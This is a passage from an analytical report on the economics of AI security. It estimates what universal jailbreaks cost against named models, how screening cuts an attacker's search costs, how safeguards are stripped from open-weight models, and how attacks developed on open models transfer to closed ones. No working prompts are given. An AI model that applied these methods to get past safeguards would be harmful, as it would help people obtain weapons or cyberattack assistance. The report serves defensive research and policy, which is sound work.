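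Prices could also fall because exploits stop working sooner. Suppose an agency values access to a type of phone at $1 million a year. Ignoring interest, an exploit that lasts 6.9 years, the average life expectancy in Ablon and Bogart's collection, is worth up to $6.9 million to the agency. If defenders with AI tools find such flaws after an average of one year, it is worth only $1 million. Pesoli and colleagues expect the best exploits to remain valuable because they are hard to build, but a shorter life would reduce their value even if they stayed as hard to build.

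### Reading the balance from prices

A lower exploit price therefore does not necessarily mean that attacks have become cheaper. If the price of a phone exploit falls by two thirds, from $3 million to $1 million, while its life shrinks from 6.9 years to one, the cost of a year of access more than doubles, from about $435,000 to $1 million.

Exploit prices are easier to interpret alongside the number of exploits attackers use. A fall in prices would suggest that exploits have become easier to produce if attackers were also using more zero-days. If they were using fewer, it would suggest that buyers have turned to something else or that exploits have become less useful. Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days in use in 2025, which is a starting point but leaves out any that went undetected.

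Bounties are even harder to interpret, because the software's owner sets the price. A company may raise its rewards because its software has become more secure and flaws are harder to find, or because it has fallen behind and wants more help. The curl project dropped its rewards to zero because it had too few reviewers, not because its vulnerabilities had become harmless. Total payouts also rise when more products offer bounties, and HackerOne says the number of programs that cover AI systems doubled in two years.

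The share of duplicate reports would be more useful than any of these prices. Lee says that several researchers often run AI tools on the same open-source code, which produces more duplicates, and Stenberg's slides describe the same problem at curl. Duplicates waste reviewers' time, but they also show how often independent searchers find the same flaws, and a high overlap helps defenders. Neither Lee nor Stenberg gives a duplicate rate that can be compared with the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues measured before AI.

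## The cost of breaking and hardening an AI model's safeguards

In July 2026 an automated search could find universal jailbreaks for some leading AI models for less than $300 each on average, but it found none for others. The difference seems to depend mainly on how much each developer has invested in safeguards. An attacker pays once for a jailbreak and can reuse it until somebody blocks it, while a developer that filters requests pays for every request.

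### An automated search for jailbreaks

The price estimates come from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

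The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in stages:

1. They tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where fewer than 4 worked.
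2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests from the same domain and again required half to work.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and applied the 75 percent rule.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of each | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
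| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

The average is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The whole search therefore cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 and 2 percent. Both searches succeeded most often on the same models and domains, so Timm and colleagues think the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new kinds. Experience can therefore replace much of the computing an attacker would otherwise need.

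The true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. An automated grader labeled each answer as harmful or not, and the team compared its labels with human labels on 600 answers. The grader missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of the failed attempts.

### The price of the first jailbreak

Most attackers need only one jailbreak, so the average cost of 63 is a poor guide to what they would pay. Timm and colleagues made a separate estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success. It is roughly

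price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

where a candidate is one combination of building blocks and an attempt is one request sent to the model. The attacker first screens each candidate on 8 requests. If at least half of them work, the attacker continues to 103 attempts to confirm that the candidate is reliable. With 103 attempts, a candidate that works exactly 75 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing the statistical test, while one that works 85 percent of the time has about an 80 percent chance.

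Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, and one in 100 is universal. The screen takes 8 attempts per candidate, and those that pass need another 95, so the average is 17.5 attempts, or about 88 cents. The attacker tests 100 candidates on average to find a universal one, which costs about $88. Without the screen, every candidate would need all 103 attempts and the search would cost about $515.

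In FAR.AI's estimates, screening made the first jailbreak 5 to 11 times cheaper. Even a very short screen helped, but past a certain length, additional screening requests cost more than they saved. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median cost across the five domains was $3,300 with no screen, $285 with a screen of three requests and $979 with a screen of 30.

The full formula also corrects for near-duplicates. If ten working candidates are all minor variations on one idea, the attacker has only one idea to find, which takes longer than finding any one of ten unrelated ideas. The correction therefore raises the estimate when the successful candidates share most of their building blocks.

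| Domain | First jailbreak, Grok 4.5 | First jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The prices in this table are higher than the averages of $58 and $278, which count every near-duplicate as a separate find and combine all five domains. The table prices discount near-duplicates, include the longer confirmation test and cover each domain separately.

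The dollar amounts depend on how sure the attacker wants to be. Timm and colleagues varied the confirmation test from 21 to 441 attempts, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. The models' ranking by cost stayed the same under every setting they tried, so it is more reliable than any single dollar amount.

### What $14,200 means

If no candidate works, FAR.AI has no success rate to put in the formula, so it uses a standard statistical rule. When none of 1,000 random candidates succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. An attacker would therefore have to test at least about 330 candidates on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200. This lower bound applies to all five domains for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and to biology for the other two models.

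The true cost could be far higher than $14,200, or a universal jailbreak of this kind may not exist. But this lower bound applies only to attackers who search the same pool of building blocks, and an attacker with a better method might pay less.

Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, which change in response to what the model does. Each adaptive attack needs its own long search against the live model, which would have been feasible for a handful of requests but not for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests. Adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop working. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist cheap, widely available attacks, but weak evidence that they would resist a determined expert.

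Other omissions make attacks look cheaper than they are. The estimate assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. It also leaves out the risk of getting caught. Screening 1,000 candidates on 8 requests each means sending 8,000 harmful requests to a company that can read them and close the account. The team checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some jailbreaks may be less useful to an attacker than they appear.

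### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long its specialists need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, the labor cost would have risen from $25 to more than $1,050.

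That increase compares only two systems, so it is not a growth rate. The 10-minute attack was also already public, while the later system required a new attack. A more typical pair of old and new models might differ much less. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, including those with better safeguards. The jailbroken models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

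Safeguards also vary in strength within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Across companies, recent models took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. FAR.AI's search similarly found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5 but found one for each of the other domains. Grok 4.5's biological safeguards had improved since Grok 4.3, for which the expert's combinations had produced ten universal jailbreaks.

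Davies attributes the progress more to money and engineering effort than to smarter models. In a public attack contest run by the institute and the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Companies have put most of their effort into biology, where the institute thinks strict filters are easier to justify because fewer legitimate users need the same information. Strict filters are harder to justify in cybersecurity, because a defender looking for flaws may send the same request as an intruder.

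### Adversarial training as an automated loop

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, automated adversarial training to measure how its cost grows. Each round had the same steps:

1. An attack program alters 200 training examples until the current model gets them wrong, or until it runs out of attempts.
2. The program adds these examples to a pool of attacks from earlier rounds.
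3. The model trains on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered, so that it learns to resist attacks without getting worse at its normal task.
4. The next round attacks the newly trained model.

On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent. More rounds reduced it to below 5 percent for models of every size. An attacker who used more compute could still raise the success rate.

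Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend to keep up. They held the attack success rate at 2 percent and compared the computing used for defense, D, with the computing the attacker needed, A. For a model of a given size, the relation was roughly

A = c × D^k

where c is a constant and k was below 1 for every size they studied. If k were 0.5, doubling the defense would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much, and the developer would have to quadruple its spending to double the attacker's cost. At a fixed model size, then, the attacker can offset each doubling of defense with less than a doubling of attack.

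Attackers don't necessarily spend less overall. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has to search for a new attack on each input, while the developer's training protects the model on all of them. A universal jailbreak would remove much of the developer's advantage, because one search would cover many requests.

Increasing model size helped the defender. Larger models needed more compute per training round but fewer rounds, and for a given amount of compute used on defense, they took more compute to attack. If the trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. Without adversarial training, however, larger models were not always harder to attack. On a spam-detection task, a model with 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack.

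The models in these experiments were very different from a commercial chatbot. Most were classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam, and the largest one given adversarial training had about 12 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues tried three attacks and only one defense. Their results may apply more directly to the filters around a chatbot, since many of those are classifiers too.

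A new kind of attack can also undo the defender's gains. Larger models stayed fairly robust when the attack changed slightly, but no model reliably resisted an attack that differed more from those in its training. The developer then has to train the model again on the new attack, much as a software maintainer has to search for bugs again when someone invents a better fuzzer.

### What later studies found about model size

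Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the data that Howe and colleagues had released, using a method registered in advance. The analysis covers eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on the spam task. The computing needed to bring attack success down to 10 percent grew as

N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computing for its defense. Pretraining, the main stage of building a model, costs about ten times as much for these models when they are ten times as large. Defense fell from about 0.3 percent of the pretraining budget for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

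The estimate may be too favorable to large models. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which probably inflated the cost for small models. The four smallest sizes all trained for the same number of rounds, but their data were too sparse to settle the question. Canale also held attack strength fixed, so the result describes the defender's costs but not how quickly attackers can catch up.

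Canale also found that models trained against a weak attack never reached the 10 percent target against a stronger one, whatever their size. The stronger attack's lowest success rates were 15 to 35 percent. So a developer needs attack tools about as good as its opponents', which is a reason to pay for automated red-teaming even if the same methods later help attackers.

The benefit of model size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests.

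| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the model's internals | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewritten by another model after each failure | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made prompts | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Computation is measured here in trillions of arithmetic operations. For an attacker who picks the method that needs the least computation, the amount required would rise only 2.8-fold, and ready-made prompts still succeeded on 94 percent of the requests within ten tries. Most of the 20-fold increase probably comes from running the larger model, because the attack runs it over a hundred times at each step. Howe and colleagues' larger models took more computation to attack partly for the same reason. If the developer hosts the model, an attacker pays the developer's prices, which may not closely track the computing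 cost.

Later training can also weaken safeguards. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. Ready-made prompts took 52.4 trillion operations to break the version trained only on example answers, and 25.7 trillion to break the version produced two stages later. In another model, extra safety training increased the computation needed to break it with ready-made prompts by about 16 percent, but made it easier to break with the attack calculated from its internals. These were all small models with public weights, and the study did not test attacks designed around a particular defense. Still, a developer that changes its model has to test the safeguards again and may have to repeat some of the hardening.

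### What an attacker pays

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) reports the full cost of its automated jailbreak search. The system ran for about 15.4 hours and cost $115.85 in model fees. It used no human labeling and no dedicated hardware for model training.

| Targets | Fees | Successful prompts | Fees per successful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four moderately defended models | $41.07 | 579 | $0.07 |
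| Two better-defended models | $74.78 | 258 | $0.29 |

These prices are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because a success here is one prompt that got one harmful answer, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a domain. The prompts were also unreliable against the two better-defended models. When the researchers resent them, the prompts worked about 29 percent of the time on one model and 43 percent on the other.

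For the easier targets, the number of successes grew almost linearly with spending, whereas in fuzzing each new bug tends to cost more than the last. But most of the successful prompts repeated a few ideas. Against the better-defended models, two methods accounted for 97 percent of successes, and the system ran for a long time with little success before it found them. The low price per prompt is mostly the price of reusing a known method. If only distinct weaknesses were counted, the cost of finding each new one would probably rise.

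Checking the answers was again the largest expense, as checking often is for software flaws. Three AI judges examined every answer, and running them accounted for 54 to 72 percent of the total cost. After the search, testing the collected prompts on another model cost only $1 to $3. An attacker can therefore try the same prompts on every available model and use any whose safeguards fail.

### What a provider pays

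A provider pays for safeguards whether or not anyone is attacking. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Timm and colleagues. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the filters added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

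If a provider handled a million requests that cost 1 cent each, the filters would add $2,370 in computing costs and 3,800 refusals. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the million would include only 10 dangerous ones, so nearly all the extra refusals would affect people with harmless questions. Those people would not get an answer, and some may stop using the service.

The successor needs much less computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that it uses one fortieth of the computing of a single large classifier that reads each whole exchange, and that it refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic, which would be 500 of the same million requests. The 40-fold saving is relative to that large classifier, not the 2025 filters, so the 23.7 percent overhead did not necessarily fall by a factor of 40.

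Much of the saving comes from following a cheap screen with an expensive check, as FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker does. Suppose a simple filter adds 0.5 percent to the cost of every request and passes 2 percent of requests to a better filter that adds 25 percent. The average overhead is 0.5 + 0.02 × 25, or 1 percent. The simple filter can be set to flag requests on weak evidence, because the better one corrects most of its false alarms before any user notices.

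Even a cheap filter costs more in total than a jailbreak. A provider that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay $10 million a year for a filter with 1 percent overhead, while a jailbreak of a poorly defended model costs a few hundred dollars. The comparison is a little unfair to the defender, since the $10 million covers every user and every attacker. Filtering costs also grow with the number of requests, so a larger provider pays more in total but the same amount per user.

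A provider can make a jailbreak less valuable by detecting it sooner, even if it is no harder to find. If a $307 jailbreak works for 1,000 requests, each answer costs the attacker about 31 cents. If monitoring catches it after 10 requests, each answer costs about $31, and the attacker has to pay for another search and perhaps another account.

### The cheapest model to break

One company's spending on safeguards does less good if attackers can switch to another company's model. FAR.AI announced its results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), whose subtitle calls frontier AI only as safe as its weakest model. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses to help with a chemical weapon could look for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at an expected cost of about $102, and spending more on Claude Fable 5's safeguards would not change that cost.

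The stronger safeguards still matter if the less capable model can't do the attacker's task. The attacker's cost is then the lowest price of jailbreaking any model that can do it.

Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which no known or easily found version of the attacks they tested should work reliably. They argue that companies could meet it with defenses that competitors already use in their products and have described publicly. This would save the slower companies much of the research cost, but they would still have to pay for filtering and testing, and their models would still wrongly refuse some requests. The strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's test followed more than a year of repeated attacks and repairs.

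The UK AI Security Institute sees strong safeguards mainly as a way to gain time. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability with weaker safeguards or in an open-weight model. The institute argues that until then, society can put the ability to good use and prepare for its misuse.

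## What changes when a model's weights are public

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its means of limiting misuse. Publication also gives defenders a cheap tool that they can run privately, even if no AI company has let them use its strongest models. In 2026 the best open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed models, whose weights stay private. Many organizations need a large part of that time to install a fix.

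### Defenses that a download removes

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, every request and answer passes through its systems, which makes some defenses possible. The table shows what happens to those defenses when the model's weights are public, based on *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Defense | While the developer runs the model | On a downloaded copy |
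|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Cover every user | Whoever runs the copy can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Can reveal a suspicious series of requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | Cut off a known attacker | There is no account to ban |
| Corrections | Reach all users at once | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use of the model | Copies keep working |
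| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | Works until somebody trains it away |

The Chinese company Z.ai faced this problem with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first.

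The remaining safeguards were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests with simple techniques, which never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published the study for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers found much the same with another company's model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated network. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

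Even at the lower attack success rate of 64 percent, a model has little protection against somebody who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 95 percent of the time. On a closed service, repeated attempts may attract attention and lose the attacker an account, but nobody else sees them on a private copy.

### One person pays to remove the safeguards

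According to AISI, refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights. For some models, attackers don't need to reverse it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a compiled program functions, but AISI's testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. That model's tasks cost about 28 cents each, so the repeats probably cost less than a dollar.

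When a safeguard does take work to remove, only one person has to do it. If that person spends R dollars and n people use the result, the average cost is

R / n + the cost of running the model

When a model's weights are public, only one person has to pay to remove its safeguards, because that person can share the altered copy. If someone spends $1,000 on the removal and shares the copy with 10,000 people, the removal costs 10 cents per user. If the developer makes removal a hundred times as expensive, it still costs only $10 per user. The higher price protects the public only if nobody who can afford it is willing to pay and share the result. By contrast, a jailbreak of a closed model stops working for everyone once the developer blocks it.

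Altered copies of GLM-5.3 seem to have spread quickly. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) says that versions without restrictions were circulating online by the end of September. AI agents write that site's articles, and this one summarizes another outlet's report, so it is weak evidence of how widely people use the copies.

Running an open-weight model still costs money, but often less than using a closed one. The table uses prices that AISI took from the developers' price lists.

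| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attack on a simulated network | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same, for another pair | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The prices for long attacks cover 100 million tokens, whether or not the attack succeeds. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but made less progress on the simulated network than the other models.

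An attacker who wants complete privacy also needs suitable hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. An attacker could rent machines or use a company that hosts the model, but the hosting company can add filters and monitoring. The largest open-weight models are therefore somewhat harder to use in secret than small ones.

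### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering relevant texts out of the training data, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested for biological weapons. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where later training can expose it again. A filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch, so an attacker needs suitable texts and more training. The protection is weaker if the attacker can give the model a document with the missing information.

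Removing material from a model's training data suits a narrow topic with few relevant texts and little use in ordinary work. Hacking, by contrast, overlaps heavily with programming. A code change that corrects a size calculation in an image viewer teaches a model how to fix that kind of bug, and also what the bug looks like and why it is dangerous. Removing all such material would make the model a worse programming assistant.

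Zhuo and colleagues argue that filtering training data misses the main source of hacking ability, which is general skill at reasoning and writing code. A model with that skill can find a flaw in a program that never appeared in its training data, and it can look up techniques while it works. The filter also has to catch nearly everything useful, because an attacker can accept many failed attempts.

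Software also gives a model quick feedback. An agent can run an exploit, see where it failed and revise it, using experiments to make up for some missing knowledge. It can't test a biological procedure the same way, because that would require a laboratory.

### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, offers a rare comparison of a model with and without security-related data filtered out of its training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced the increase to security material in a general data set and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed security-related data from both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

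The company then tested exploit-building on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target, with the target's usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

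| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, test version without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The released model is still much better at building exploits than Kimi K3. The score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57 without it, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase.

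The filtering also has little effect on an attacker's costs. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the unfiltered version would succeed in about 54 percent of single attempts and the released version in about 43 percent. An exploit would take an average of 2.4 attempts with the released version, about 28 percent more than the 1.8 needed with the unfiltered one. With Kimi K3, it would take about eight. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the extra training reduced the number of attempts far more than the filtering increased it.

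Filtering the training data from the start might have a larger effect. Moonshot's product site describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The comparison also does not show how quickly someone with the weights could restore the lost ability by training the model on the missing kind of data.

Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it never managed to run its own code on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most capable models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Moonshot's tasks may therefore be considerably easier, which would make a score of 81 percent less alarming than it looks. The comparison between the two versions is still useful because both were given the same test.

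An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can also switch to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher. According to Axios, Z.ai made the opposite choice from Moonshot and trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments. One company's filtering limits what attackers can do only if its model would otherwise have been the best one they could download.

### Making weights hard to retrain

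Developers who expect attackers to retrain the model can also try to make that retraining fail. During training, the developer simulates such an attack, checks whether it restores the dangerous ability, and adjusts the weights to make the next attack less effective. This resembles the adversarial training in the previous section, except that the attacks change the model's weights instead of the wording of a request.

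If a developer claims that a model's safeguards resist tampering, the claim holds only for the attacks the developer tried. The safeguards might withstand 1,000 steps of retraining but fail after 10,000, or after 500 with different data or settings. To show how strong the defense is, the developer has to report how much computing and data the attacks used and how many methods it tried. The relevant budget is the most determined attacker's, because one attacker who succeeds can share the modified model with everyone else.

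In a 2025 study cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent jailbreak defenses, adapting the attack to the design of each. According to the original tests of these defenses, almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The defenses dealt with the wording of requests, so the result does not show how often attempts to protect weights fail. It is still a reason for caution, because an attacker with the weights has more ways to adapt and can try them without a time limit.

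Zhuo and colleagues are also skeptical of a related method, which edits a model's internal representations to suppress a behavior. They argue that small changes in context can get around such edits, particularly in long tasks where an agent's behavior develops over many steps.

### Practicing on open models to attack closed ones

Public weights can also help people attack models whose weights are private. Some jailbreaks have to be calculated from a model's internals, which outsiders cannot see in a closed model. An attacker can calculate the jailbreak on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one. The closed model's provider sees only the finished attempts, because the failed trials took place on the open-weight model.

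Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how well jailbreaks developed on an open model work against a closed one, using the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to stand in for the closed model. Jailbreaks computed on another open model worked on about 15 percent of 200 harmful requests. The same method worked on 36 percent when used directly on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Jailbreaks therefore seem much less effective when they are developed on a different model, though the two targets also differ in size.

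Even with a 15 percent success rate, this attack can be cheap. One run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor. At a hypothetical $1 an hour, an attacker would spend at most $10 on processor time to get about 30 successful jailbreaks, or at most about 33 cents each, plus the price of sending the requests.

The result is only a rough guide to commercial models, which often also have separate filters. The practice model is Tulu 3 in the paper's text but a small Qwen2.5 model in its results table. If it was Qwen2.5, the attack could work less well on another company's model, because Qwen2.5 and the target come from the same developer and may share weaknesses.

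Public weights help attackers most with methods that need thousands of trials, because the provider of a closed model might notice those trials and ban the account. They help less with simpler jailbreaks, which attackers can already reuse from one closed model to another with little effort.

### The case for publishing weights

Many defenders need a model they control. A hospital or a weapons manufacturer may be unable to send its source code to an AI company, but it can run an open-weight model on its own machines. AISI notes that no data then goes back to the developer, that users can adapt the model to a particular task, and that no provider can change or withdraw it. A security team can therefore test a model once and keep using the same version.

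Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders cannot safely depend on a few leading companies, which could raise prices, refuse access or keep outsiders from checking how their tools work. Access to Mythos Preview, for example, is restricted. Z.ai says that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. Moonshot makes a similar argument for teams maintaining old code that rarely gets a security review.

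At AISI's prices, a volunteer project with $1,000 could pay for about 66 tasks with Opus 4.6 or 163 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, if both models can do them. Aspen Digital cites tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 did well against newer closed models at finding flaws and investigating incidents, at half the cost. Attackers get the same prices, but a volunteer project usually has less money than a criminal group, so it may gain more from a cheap tool.

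Open-weight models are also less likely to refuse legitimate requests, such as a defender's request for an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. GLM-5.3's weak safeguards therefore help some of its users. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can help defenders too.

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more thoroughly than a closed one. They can look at its internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and measure attacks that require the weights. AISI says some of its safety research depends on such access. A company that keeps its weights private can give selected researchers similar access, but it decides who gets it and for how long.

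Public weights would add less if closed companies offered cheap access to every volunteer maintainer, as Anthropic has begun to do with its free scans. They would still matter to organizations that cannot send their code elsewhere, and to anyone outside the companies' chosen groups. As for the harm, *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to that model by October 6. But the model had been public for little more than a month, and victims seldom know which model an attacker used.

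### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders get a head start when a closed model shows an ability before any open-weight model does. Testers usually estimate the length of that head start by finding the closed model that performed about as well as today's best open one and comparing their release dates.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
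| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, the same tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The CAISI result comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up. AISI says its setup probably understates what open models can do, because its testers did not tune it for them.

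Results for the newer GLM-5.3 are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) combines many security tests and puts the model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts those months back from October to about April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the lag would be two months shorter if counted to its release. Estimates may therefore differ partly because they use different end dates.

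In the comparison Blanco describes, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. GLM-5.3 did less well at longer attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. AISI also found a longer lag on its simulated network than on short tasks, so closed models may keep more of their lead in long attacks.

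An open-weight model can first succeed at a task sooner than the average lag suggests. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had finished it in 1 of 10 attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can run the model ten times. Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

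Past lags between closed and open models are an unreliable guide to the next one. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model from how long open models will take to reach the level of today's best closed model. Defenders need to know the second, which nobody can measure yet. The essay also points out that the first model to pass a threshold may have been lucky. Since benchmarks usually include more closed models, this can make closed models look further ahead than they are.

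The events of 2026 show how quickly an estimate can go out of date. AISI warned in the summer that its 4-to-7-month figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made. Kimi K3 then failed to gain control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. A month later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

### What defenders can do with the head start

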